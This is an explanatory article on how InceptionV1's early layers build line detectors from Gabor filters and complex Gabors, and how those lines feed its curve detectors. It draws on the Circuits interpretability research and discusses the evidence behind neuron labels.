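# Line detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1

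## InceptionV1 and how its neurons were catalogued

A line detector is a neuron in an image-recognition network that fires most strongly when a straight line at one orientation crosses the patch of image it covers. InceptionV1, which a team led by Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories, contains many of them. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI grouped the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers by what they seemed to detect. There are separate groups for straight lines, edges, colours, textures and curves.

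InceptionV1 learned its line detectors during training; nobody designed them. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described the network in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It has 22 layers and nearly seven million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to pick the right one of 1,000 categories, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. Under the name GoogLeNet, it set a new state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet competition. Training rewarded only correct categories, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) remark in *Curve Detectors* that the network had no explicit incentive to form neurons people could understand.

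Olah's team ran the Circuits project with outside collaborators to learn whether people could reverse-engineer such a network. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the neurons to its variables, which someone has to name before the program makes sense. The team ultimately wanted to understand the weights, but Olah said in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that nobody can understand them without first understanding the neurons they connect. This is why the team catalogued neurons so early in the project.

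Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the project's opening essay, rested the work on three claims that they themselves called speculative:

- Features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activity and often just single neurons, are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can rigorously study and understand those too.
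- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks (universality), a claim for which the essay had only anecdotal evidence.

A circuit here is a part of the network made up of some neurons, or other features, and the weights between them. Many of the circuits the project studied contain fewer than a dozen features.

### Five layers and their weights

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it processes an image with small filters. A filter in the first layer covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. It multiplies each of those 147 values by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. (Replacing negative totals with zero is called ReLU.) The network applies the same filter, with the same weights, at positions across the whole image, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs.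 Each filter counts as one neuron, also called a unit or channel, even though the network applies a first-layer filter at 12,544 positions in every image.

The design that Szegedy and colleagues published confirms the figure of 1,056:

| Layer | Neurons | Weights from one input neuron or colour | Positions in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 grid | 112×112 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 (a single number) | 56×56 |
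| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 grid | 56×56 |
| mixed3a | 256 | depends on the branch | 28×28 |
| mixed3b | 480 | depends on the branch | 28×28 |

The maps shrink because pooling steps between some of the layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Szegedy and colleagues counted conv2d1 as a layer but gave it no separate row in their table. They listed its 64 filters, which prepare the input to conv2d2, in the conv2d2 row and gave that row a depth of two layers. Without conv2d1, the total would be 992 neurons.

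From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs are the maps of earlier neurons instead of pixels. If $a_i(x,y)$ is the activity of earlier neuron $i$ at position $(x,y)$, the activity of later neuron $o$ is

$$a_o(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_o + \sum_i \sum_{u,v} W_{io}[u,v]\; a_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

where $b_o$ is the constant and $u,v$ run over the cells of the filter. Pick one earlier neuron and one later neuron, and what remains of $W$ is a small grid of positive and negative numbers. A positive number in the left-hand cell means that the earlier neuron, when it fires just to the left, excites the later one. A negative number there means that it inhibits it. These grids are the raw material for everything the project claims about how one detector arises from others. A neuron in conv2d2 has 64 of them, each 3 by 3. A neuron in conv2d1 has only 64 single numbers, so it can combine earlier neurons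 at one position but cannot arrange them in space.

The last two layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, each split into four parallel branches and then join the branches' outputs into one layer. Three branches use filters of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 respectively, and the fourth pools first. Large filters over many inputs need many weights, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first pass their input through a narrow layer of 1×1 filters, called a bottleneck. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, 192 input neurons feed 16 bottleneck channels, which feed 32 output neurons. This takes about 15,900 weights, where a direct connection would take 153,600. In mixed3b, the same branch goes from 256 inputs through 32 channels to 96 outputs. The count of 1,056 excludes these bottleneck channels.

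It also leaves a gap in the story, because no single grid of weights connects a mixed3a neuron to a 5×5 neuron in mixed3b. Olah's team filled the gap by multiplication. If $A_{ik}$ is the weight from input neuron $i$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and $B_{ko}[u,v]$ is the grid from that channel to output neuron $o$, the combined grid is

$$W_{io}[u,v] = \sum_k A_{ik}\, B_{ko}[u,v]$$

Researchers can read the resulting 5×5 grid like any other. Voss and colleagues recommend skipping the bottleneck in this way because it compresses so much information into a few channels that each one often responds to several unrelated things.

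The formula only approximates what the network computes, because a ReLU sits between the two steps. Suppose an earlier neuron has a weight of −1 into a bottleneck channel, and the channel has a weight of +2 into the later neuron. The product, −2, marks the earlier neuron as inhibitory, but if the channel is already at zero, extra activity in the earlier neuron changes nothing. Voss and colleagues also describe a case where multiplying the weights hides a real connection. Some mixed3b neurons respond to object boundaries with fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, regardless of which side is which. When the team multiplied the weights across a full layer, back to conv2d2, fine texture seemed to have no effect on these neurons. It actually has strong positive and negative effects, which cancel out when the weights are multiplied. This example skips a full layer of neurons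 as well as a bottleneck, so it is a harsher test of the method than the catalogue's 5×5 grids normally are. Even so, a near-zero entry in one of those grids is weak evidence that two neurons do not interact.

### What counted as evidence for a label

Olah's team labelled neurons mainly from the artificial images and photographs that make them fire, their incoming weights, and their outgoing weights to the next layer.

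The artificial image comes from feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with random noise, calculate how each pixel would have to change to make the chosen neuron fire more, change the pixels slightly, and repeat. On its own, this procedure mostly produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalizing sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive. The penalty also suppresses genuine edges, which matters for line detectors.

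A major advantage of this method is that everything in the finished image is there because it caused the neuron to fire more, whereas a photograph also contains many things that just happened to be in the frame. But the method shows only what makes the neuron fire very strongly. If a neuron responds to two kinds of thing, the image may show only one, though generating several images that differ from each other helps. The image also doesn't show what the neuron responds to when it fires weakly, and most of its firing is weak.

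Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, pressed the objection much further using InceptionV1. They first rewired the network's last layer so that each unit's visualization showed a different unit's picture, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody suspects such deliberate tampering in the original network, but their second test used that network unmodified. They took visualizations of last-layer units, each of which stands for one category, and compared the activity these images caused in every earlier layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same category. Through the first two thirds of the network, the two patterns of activity differed about as much as those caused by photographs of different categories. They also proved that if nothing else is known about a neural network, the images that excite a unit most and least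 are not enough to predict its response to a new image, even roughly.

It is unclear how far these results apply to early vision. The second test measured units at the far end of the network, whose visualizations depend on every layer before them. It did not measure neurons like those in conv2d2, which have only two layers beneath them. The proof applies to any layer, but only to someone who has just the visualizations, and Olah's team also had the weights. Based on their results, Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations to form a hypothesis and something else to confirm it, which still seems right for the catalogue.

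Photographs show how a neuron responds to the kind of image the network was trained on, and they can reveal a second, unrelated stimulus that the visualization missed. But they can't separate the feature that excites the neuron from others that usually appear with it. Cammarata and colleagues report that many of the photographs that most excite one curve-detecting neuron in mixed3b are pictures of clocks, so on that evidence alone it might be mistaken for a clock detector. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, warns against looking only at the top-scoring images, and instead drew random samples from ten bands of activity between zero and the neuron's maximum.

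Incoming weights provide a different kind of evidence because they show the mechanism. If a supposed curve detector has positive weights from smaller curve detectors, and those weights lie along a curve, they support the label in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of pictures. But this interpretation relies on the labels in the layer below, so a mistake there can lead to mistakes in later layers. The evidence is also partial, because the catalogue's circuit diagrams show the inputs with the strongest weights and leave out a long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of the explanation lies in those smaller weights.

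Researchers can use a neuron's outgoing weights to check whether later layers use it as its label suggests. For example, circle detectors take input from curve detectors, as expected. But Olah's team found neurons in mixed3a that respond to triangles, and the next layer often seems to use them only as detectors of several edges at once, in which case "triangle detector" describes what excites the neuron better than it describes the neuron's function.

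Researchers can run stronger tests by drawing artificial shapes and varying them systematically, rotating photographs to see whether one neuron takes over from another, or setting the weights by hand and checking that the copy behaves like the original. Olah and colleagues list these tests alongside the four kinds of evidence above, and the team carried them all out for the curve detectors of mixed3b. Even for those neurons, they allow that they might have missed a rare second stimulus that the neurons also respond to.

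### Families, and how closely anyone looked

A neuron family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, most often one shape at several orientations. Families made the cataloguing manageable, because a person who understands one member has a good idea of the rest. Olah's team grouped the neurons by hand and regarded many of the families as categories of convenience.

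Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors of mixed3b and spent months, while many other neurons in the catalogue got a few minutes of attention. They defend the quick labels by arguing that the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance, and that their own first impression of the curve detectors held up. This is encouraging, but curve detectors are only one family, and an unusually easy one to recognize, so the example gives little idea of how often a first impression is wrong.

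In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. One neuron they could not explain was number 44 in conv2d1. Gorton returned to it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a larger set. The neuron was found to contribute to several features: brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, and edges regardless of their exact position. Gorton also separated a mixed3b neuron that responds to boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. These are examples and not the result of a systematic survey of the layers, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the catalogue's labels cover a mixture of features.

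Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and their origin is in dispute. *Zoom In* proposed that networks spread features across shared neurons to save space. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote it, now attributes polysemantic neurons to InceptionV1's architecture and the weak tools of the time. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reports that architectural improvements alone raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%. He presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis, and the last layer is far from neuron 44. The early layers were always easier to interpret, and researchers still use them as a reference. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), for example, tests a new method on InceptionV1's curve neurons because the correct answer there is already known.

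## What a line detector is and how it is built

Line detectors first appear in conv2d2, the third layer. Olah's team used the name for neurons that respond more to a single longer line than to a Gabor pattern, the small patch of light and dark stripes that excites many first-layer neurons. They classified about 25% of the layer, or roughly 48 of its 192 neurons, as line detectors. They said only that one might describe these neurons that way, which is reasonable because all the simple shape detectors in conv2d2 still fire moderately when only part of their shape is present. No sharp boundary separates a line detector from a neuron that responds to short edges, so another person sorting the same neurons could easily get a somewhat different count.

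The catalogue distinguishes line detectors from shifted line detectors, which presumably respond to lines that pass to one side of the centre. Other neurons in conv2d2 detect tiny curves, corners, lines that spread out from a point, textures and colours, and one detects a very small circle. Cammarata studied the line groups in detail for a later article on how curve detectors work, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports line-like neurons two layers after conv2d2, in mixed3b, that get part of their input from neurons that detect fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

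In the published design, a horizontal line can excite a conv2d2 neuron along at most 19 pixels, less than a tenth of the image's 224-pixel width. A first-layer filter covers 7 by 7 pixels, and pooling widens this to 11 by 11 for a neuron in conv2d1. Neighbouring conv2d1 positions lie 4 pixels apart, so the 3 by 3 grid that feeds a conv2d2 neuron covers 19 by 19 pixels.

### Neurons that are easy to confuse with line detectors

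| Neuron | Layer | What excites it |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor filter | conv2d0 | An edge or a few stripes at one orientation and position, with light and dark in a fixed order |
| Complex Gabor | conv2d1 | An edge at one orientation, with little regard to its exact position or to which side is dark |
| Line detector | conv2d2 | A single longer line at one orientation |
| Angle detector | mixed3a | Two straight edges that meet at an angle |

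"Edge detector" is a looser term that can refer to either of the first two. *Curve Detectors* uses it for neurons in conv2d1. It also refers to "lines" in conv2d0, the first layer, which by the catalogue's definition has Gabor filters but no line detectors. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, an online summary of the catalogue, likewise describes 85% of the first layer as detectors for lines and contrasting colours. Its line detectors are Gabor filters, which respond to a field of stripes at least as well as to a single line.

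*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the small-circle detector and the diverging-line detectors of conv2d2 as products of a "line" circuit. The circuit's inputs are complex Gabors that the article calls line-like. They cannot be line detectors in the catalogue's sense, because those first appear in conv2d2, and neurons in the same layer do not take input from each other.

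The circle detector and the diverging-line detector combine the same edges in different arrangements. In each outer cell of the 3 by 3 grid, edges at right angles to the direction of the centre excite the circle detector, such as a vertical edge in the right-hand cell or a horizontal edge in the top one. Edges that point towards the centre excite the diverging-line detector. Both neurons combine every orientation and have no preferred one. The diverging-line detector responds to lines but is not a line detector, because a line detector needs the same orientation in several cells in a row.

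### From Gabor filters to lines

A Gabor filter is a wave of light and dark stripes that fades out towards the edge of a patch. With vertical stripes, its weights are

$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda} + \varphi\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the spacing of the stripes, $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch and $\varphi$, the phase, sets where the stripes fall within it. Changing $\varphi$ by 180° swaps light and dark.

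One such filter misses many of the edges at its own orientation. If a matching pattern of stripes slides sideways across it, the filter's total rises and falls roughly like $\cos s$, where $s$ is the distance the pattern has moved, counted as an angle so that one full cycle of stripes is 360°. For half of each cycle the total is negative, and the ReLU cuts it to zero. But Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, both in InceptionV1 and in the other vision networks that Olah's team examined. The second filter fires where the first one doesn't. A conv2d1 neuron with equal positive weights from both receives

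$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\cos s) = |\cos s|$$

which is the same whichever stripes are dark. This still drops to zero twice per cycle. A second pair of filters, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the first, adds $|\sin s|$, and the sum $|\cos s| + |\sin s|$ always stays between 1 and about 1.41. With four filters, the neuron responds to the stripes wherever they fall. *Structuring Sparsity* mentions a classical model of the visual cortex, the energy model that Adelson and Bergen published in 1985, which squares the outputs before adding them. Since $\cos^2 s + \sin^2 s = 1$, its response doesn't vary with position at all.

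An idealized complex Gabor needs no spatial arrangement, so the 1×1 filters of conv2d1 are enough to build it. The pooling step before conv2d1 should add some further tolerance to position. The real filters are messier than this ideal. Olah's team suspects that the training signal did not reach InceptionV1's first layer very well. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely visible changes to an image can dramatically alter a neuron's response, and it describes this problem as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1.

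The third layer can arrange its inputs in space, and it forms lines by placing complex Gabors of one orientation end to end. A toy example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Take a single horizontal complex Gabor whose activity is 1 wherever a horizontal edge or line is present and 0 elsewhere. Give a conv2d2 neuron this grid of weights over it, and a constant of −1.5:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ +1 & +1 & +1 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

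| Pattern under the grid | Total before the ReLU | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| One long line through the middle row | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A line through two of the three middle cells | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A short dash in one middle cell | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| A field of parallel lines, filling all nine cells | 3 − 3 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 0 |
| One long line through the top row | −1.5 − 1.5 = −3 | 0 |

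The constant keeps the detector from responding to the short dash. Without the negative rows, the field of parallel lines would score as high as the single line. The two-cell line produces weak activity, much as real conv2d2 neurons respond moderately to incomplete shapes. Moving the positive weights to the top row would give a detector for a shifted line.

*Curve Detectors* gives a similar account of the real neurons. A line or curve detector has to distinguish a strong line with contrast around it from a repeating texture, and seems to do so through weak inhibition from parallel lines on either side. The toy example suggests why the inhibition should be weak. In InceptionV1, the patches under neighbouring cells are 11 pixels wide and only 4 pixels apart. They overlap so much that a single line probably also excites the complex Gabors in the rows above and below it. If those six cells reached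 even half strength, the toy neuron's total would fall from 1.5 to 0, and it would not respond to its own preferred line.

### Combing

Short lines at right angles to the main line also excite line detectors a little. In feature visualizations, these short lines stick out from the main line like the teeth of a comb, and Cammarata and colleagues call the effect combing. They studied it mainly in curve detectors but also observed it in line detectors and in basically every shape detector that derives from lines.

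The paper lists several possible explanations for combing and favours none of them. Many curves in the modern world have perpendicular lines attached, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also help later layers detect fur, or a perpendicular line may provide the greatest possible contrast in orientation with the main line. For line detectors, the first two explanations look weaker than the third. Spokes and clock faces would explain combing along curves, though fences and rulers could explain it along straight lines. The fur explanation looks weaker because curve detectors also show combing in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and these networks are not trained to tell dog breeds apart.

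The last explanation is that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit. In conv2d1, edge detectors receive inhibition from perpendicular lines in the layer below. If a horizontal line detector has small positive weights from vertical edge detectors on either side of its line, horizontal stripes next to the line silence those vertical detectors, removing the excitation they provided. The ReLU limits this indirect inhibition, whereas with direct negative weights a stronger texture always inhibits more. The same positive weights would produce combing, because they let real vertical lines beside the main one excite the line detector.

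This would explain why the effect appears in lines and in everything made from them. It also requires the vertical edge detectors to be somewhat active even when no clear vertical line is present, because otherwise the horizontal stripes would have nothing to switch off. Researchers could measure this activity. Cammarata and colleagues offer the idea only as a possibility and leave open whether combing would persist in networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to an image.

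### Colour on either side of the line

Line detectors also use colour. A colour contrast detector responds to one hue on one side of its patch and the opposite hue on the other. Olah and colleagues examined the weights from a range of these neurons to two line detectors, one vertical and one almost horizontal. A difference in colour between the two sides of the line excites the line detector, whichever hues are involved. A change in colour from one end of the line to the other inhibits it. For the horizontal detector, blue above yellow and yellow above blue both excite it, while blue to the left of yellow inhibits it.

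The circuit resembles the step from Gabor filters to complex Gabors because the later neuron adds up opposite versions of the same pattern, so its response doesn't depend on which version is present. Olah and colleagues don't report how many other line detectors have these weights, or how much colour contributes compared with brightness.

The circuit also makes the name "line detector" slightly misleading, because these neurons probably detect long straight borders between different areas, such as the edge of a table against a carpet, as well as lines in the everyday sense. The colour weights should matter most at these borders, since a thin pencil line on white paper has the same colour on both sides. Feature visualization is poorly suited to distinguishing lines from borders, because its smoothness penalty suppresses edges. Drawings of lines and borders at various widths, like the drawn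 curves that Cammarata and colleagues used, would be a better test.

A line detector is simpler than the object boundary detectors in mixed3b. Schubert and colleagues found that one of these boundary detectors combines neurons that detect edges, colour contrast, changes in texture and the ends of lines.

### Rotated copies

Line detectors come in sets that cover different orientations. If a line in the image turns, activity passes from one neuron in the set to the next. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, borrowing a term from group theory, where a function $f$ is equivariant if

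$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation $g$ in a group. Here $x$ is a patch of the image, $f(x)$ is the list of activities of all the neurons in the set, and $g$ is a rotation. On the left, $g$ turns the image. On the right, it reorders the list, so that each neuron takes over the activity of the neuron that is one step behind it.

A line looks the same after a 180° rotation, so a set of line detectors needs to cover only 180°. Olah and colleagues group edge detectors with line detectors, and note that detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90°. Curve detectors need the full 360°, because rotating a curve by 180° makes it bend the other way. Schubert and colleagues measured the same 360° range for high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

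The colour circuit shows how the weights can produce this symmetry. Let $c(h,\theta)$ be the activity of a colour contrast detector with hue $h$ and orientation $\theta$, both in degrees. Half a turn puts each colour where its opposite was, so $c(h,\theta+180) = c(h+180,\theta)$. A line detector adds up all hues, and its colour input is therefore

$$L(\theta+180) = \sum_h c(h+180,\theta) = \sum_h c(h,\theta) = L(\theta)$$

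because both sums run over the same set of hues. The same holds for complex Gabors, with light and dark in place of opposite hues. Shifted line detectors may be an exception, since half a turn moves an off-centre line to the other side of the centre.

For lines, the closest measurement to the rotation tests that Cammarata and colleagues ran on curve detectors is in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024). Gorton showed InceptionV1 each photograph in 32 versions (16 rotations, each also mirrored) and trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict mixed3b's response to all 32 from its response to the original. Each feature this second network learned has 32 blocks of numbers, one per version, and comparing the blocks reveals the feature's symmetry. The blocks of a line feature matched again after a 180° rotation, while those of a curve feature matched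 only after a full turn. This confirms the expected pattern without hand-picked test images. However, the result covers only one line feature, which is a combination of neurons in mixed3b rather than an individual line detector in conv2d2.

*Structuring Sparsity* proposes a different reading of the 180° families. It reports a single structure in InceptionV1 that represents a curve's orientation as a closed loop, and splits this structure into components that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn. These account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The paper suggests that neurons which repeat after 180° use the second component. However, it describes those neurons as curve detectors, whereas Olah and colleagues named edge and line detectors. It also measured the components with drawings of curves, so it gives no direct evidence about which components line detectors use.

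The symmetry is only approximate. Olah and colleagues say that some families are missing rotated copies, and that one member may have slightly different weights or a small exception. A researcher who studies only one line detector can miss these differences.

### Whether the families are real

Rotation is a reason to group line detectors together, but it doesn't determine where the group should end. Olah's team called their families ad hoc, suspected that some were real, and had low confidence in others. They compared their work to Mendeleev's sorting of the chemical elements and to the classification of species before genetics, both of which were useful before anyone had a theory to justify them. They also asked whether the families reflect natural clusters or are a sorting that helps people but is otherwise somewhat arbitrary.

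Gorton's method offers some evidence that the sorting is not arbitrary. When Gorton plotted the features of mixed3b so that similar ones lay close together, they formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families proposed earlier. An ordinary sparse autoencoder separated the families much less clearly. Part of this result follows from the method. Gorton measured the similarity of two features after rotating or mirroring one to match the other as closely as possible, so rotated copies of one shape were bound to end up together. The gaps between different shapes are more informative, but divots (sharp bumps in an outline) and corners had no gap between them and formed one continuous range from rounded to angular. Lines and Gabor-like edges in conv2d2 could form a similar range, in which case the 25% figure depends on where one chooses to divide it.

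The figure is also a count of neurons, and a layer may represent more features than it has neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder that allowed for 768 features in conv2d2, four times its 192 neurons. Some of those features may detect lines that no single neuron detects cleanly, and a catalogue of neurons would miss them.

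## How line detectors contribute to curve detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that InceptionV1 builds its ten curve detectors in mixed3b mainly from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers, with many weaker connections from other neurons. Each of the ten responds to curved lines and boundaries with a particular orientation and a radius of around 60 pixels.

The essay doesn't specify which layer the line detectors are in. This matters because a neuron takes input only from the layer directly before it. Conv2d2 contains both line detectors and the first small curve detectors. Its line detectors can feed the curve detectors in mixed3a, which then feed those in mixed3b, but they can't feed the small curve detectors in their own layer or reach mixed3b directly. Any other line input to the ten curve detectors in mixed3b would have to come from line-like neurons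 in mixed3a.

| Layer | Neurons that respond to curves | Width of image they cover | Response to a curve facing the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Concentric curves, combed edges | 19 pixels | Weak |
| mixed3a | Non-concentric curve detectors | Up to 43 pixels | Weak |
| mixed3b | The ten main curve detectors | Up to 75 pixels through the curves of mixed3a | None |

Concentric curve neurons prefer several nested curves that face the same way, and Olah's team thinks they help later curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. Combed edge neurons respond to a long line with shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. They also respond to curves, and the network uses them to build later curve detectors. In mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, the curve neurons start to look like detectors for particular objects. One responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle in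 photographs, although it seems to be a detector for upward-facing curves.

Curve detectors are unevenly distributed within the layers too. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that all 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b, including circles and spirals, are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were spread at random, the chance of this would be less than one in $10^{20}$. The 5×5 branch of mixed3a has no curves and specializes in colour. The early curves are therefore in branches with smaller filters, which is why the table lists them at 43 pixels instead of 59.

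### How early curves feed later ones

Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grids of weights from the curve detectors in mixed3a to the curve detectors in mixed3b. When the two neurons respond most strongly to similar orientations, the grid has strong positive weights along an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The later neuron responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. When the two neurons respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

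When the orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger at one end of the longer curve. The curve's direction changes along its length, so an early detector that is turned slightly clockwise fits that end better than the other.

The arc of weights also rotates with the curve detector's orientation. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues showed that each of four curve detectors, spaced 90° apart, is excited by the early curve detector facing the same way and inhibited by the one facing the opposite way. They chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the other six may look messier.

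All ten neurons are in the 5×5 branch, so all of these grids skip a bottleneck, and the real inhibition may be weaker than the grids suggest. But responses to photographs also point to inhibition. For the one curve detector that Cammarata studied most closely, the images that pushed its total furthest below zero contained curves more than 45° away from its preferred orientation. If the neuron ignored such curves, they would not lower its total.

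### What a line can contribute

A short piece of a large curve is almost straight. On a circle of radius $R$, a stretch of length $s$ turns through an angle of $s/R$ radians, and its ends lie

$$d = R\left(1-\cos\frac{s}{2R}\right)$$

away from the tangent at its midpoint. For the 60-pixel radius of the mixed3b neurons, this gives:

| Length of the stretch | Turn | Distance of the ends from the tangent |
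|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 19° | 0.8 pixels |
| 60 pixels | 57° | 7 pixels |

Within the 19 pixels that a conv2d2 line detector covers, a curve of this size departs from a straight line by less than a pixel, so the detector should respond to the curve almost as well as it does to a line. This makes line detectors useful parts for a curve detector, but a single one cannot distinguish a curve from a line. Identifying a curve requires a sequence of lines whose orientation changes steadily from one position to the next.

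Position adds little at this scale. The outer cells of a 5×5 grid are centred 16 pixels from the middle, and over that distance a horizontal curve with a 60-pixel radius rises by only about 2 pixels, a quarter of a cell. Its orientation changes by about 31° from one end of the grid to the other. Tighter curves, which the same neurons also respond to, would bend more across the grid.

A line looks the same after a half turn, so it does not indicate which way a curve faces. If two curves with a radius of 60 pixels face opposite ways and touch at one point, they share a tangent there, and 10 pixels to either side they are less than 2 pixels apart.

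A toy example shows how a network could still get the direction from lines. Suppose a curve detector looks at three positions in a row, and its preferred curve has tilts of −15°, 0° and +15° there. The opposite curve has tilts of +15°, 0° and −15°. Let a line detector's activity be 1 for a line at its own orientation, 0.7 for one 15° off and 0.3 for one 30° off. The first version of the curve detector has a weight of +1 from the matching line detector at each position and a constant of −1. The second version keeps these and adds a weight of −1 from the line detector with the opposite tilt at each of the two outer positions.

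| Pattern | Total with positive weights only | Total with negative weights added |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred curve | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Straight line | 1.4 | 0 |
| Opposite curve | 0.6 | −1.4 |

With only positive weights, the neuron still responds most strongly to its target curve, but it also responds strongly to a straight line and weakly to the opposite curve. The negative weights remove both unwanted responses. The numbers are invented, and the inhibition that Olah's team documented in mixed3b comes from opposite curves, not lines, but there too negative weights suppress responses to the wrong shapes.

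In the real network, curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to the opposite curve, which Olah's team calls an echo. Those in mixed3b do not. The toy example suggests that echoes occur because early curve detectors get much of their input from edges and lines that fit both curves equally well, and that inhibition between opposite curves later removes them. This is an inference from the geometry and the weights. It fits conv2d2 less well, because the curves there are small, and tighter curves differ more from their opposites within the same patch. Researchers could test whether inhibition removes the echoes by setting the inhibitory weights into mixed3b to zero and checking whether the echoes return.

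It also suggests why the ten neurons would use early curve detectors as well as line detectors. An early curve detector already responds more strongly to one direction, despite its echo, so the next layer doesn't have to compute the direction from tilts alone.

Olah and colleagues name lines as one of the two main ingredients of curve detectors, but they give no figure for how much lines contribute compared with early curves. The weights they show in detail are all from curves to curves. *Curve Circuits* credits Olah with the first account of how curve neurons arise from lines and edges, and Cammarata with the details. Cammarata also found a group of cliff line neurons and studied how the network uses them.

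Any figure for the line detectors' share would depend partly on how neurons are classified. Olah's team counts combed edges as curve detectors because they respond to curves, although they consist of one long line with short ones attached. Classifying them as line detectors would raise the lines' share even though the network's weights would stay the same.

Triangle detectors in mixed3a are a more direct example of how the network uses conv2d2's line detectors. They combine ordinary line detectors with shifted ones, which makes sense because the sides of a triangle lie away from its centre. Later layers often use triangle detectors together with many other neurons to detect the boundaries of convex shapes, so the lines also help to find outlines that may be curved.

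### Testing one curve detector

Cammarata focused on neuron 379 of mixed3b (3b:379). It fires on about 11% of ImageNet photographs, usually weakly. Photographs that make it fire strongly contain curves like the one in its feature visualization, while those that make it fire weakly tend to contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines mostly leave its total near zero, as in the toy example.

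To check this impression, Cammarata drew a fixed number of images from each band of activity, more than 800 in all, and sorted them by hand without seeing how strongly each one had excited the neuron. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves facing more than 45° away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The groups separated cleanly by activity, and the strongest activity came almost entirely from curves.

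However, strong activity is rare, so a neuron could detect curves perfectly at the top of its range and still spend most of its time responding to something else. The team therefore weighted each level of activity $a$ by how often it occurs, $p(a)$, and asked how much of the average activity

$$E[a] = \sum_a a\,p(a)$$

came from each group. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The team considers this a conservative figure and attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

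Some of the rest is probably labelling error. Cammarata found faint curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of images, because he began to see afterimages. The team then visualized which mixed3a neurons had influenced 3b:379 in each photograph, and found subtle curves in many images that he had labelled as having none. But this check is biased towards finding curves. The visualization draws whatever the influential mixed3a neurons detect, and many of them are curve detectors, so it is likely to show curves even when the photograph has only something vaguely similar. A second person labelling the same images would have been a more independent check. As it stands, up to 45% of the neuron's average activity comes from images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve.

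Drawn shapes avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows exactly what is in them. Among drawn curves of many orientations and radii, the best excited the neuron by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph. The neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii. It also responded partially to straight edges, which can be thought of as curves with an infinite radius, but only within a narrow band of orientations. Filling in the shapes or changing their colour made little difference.

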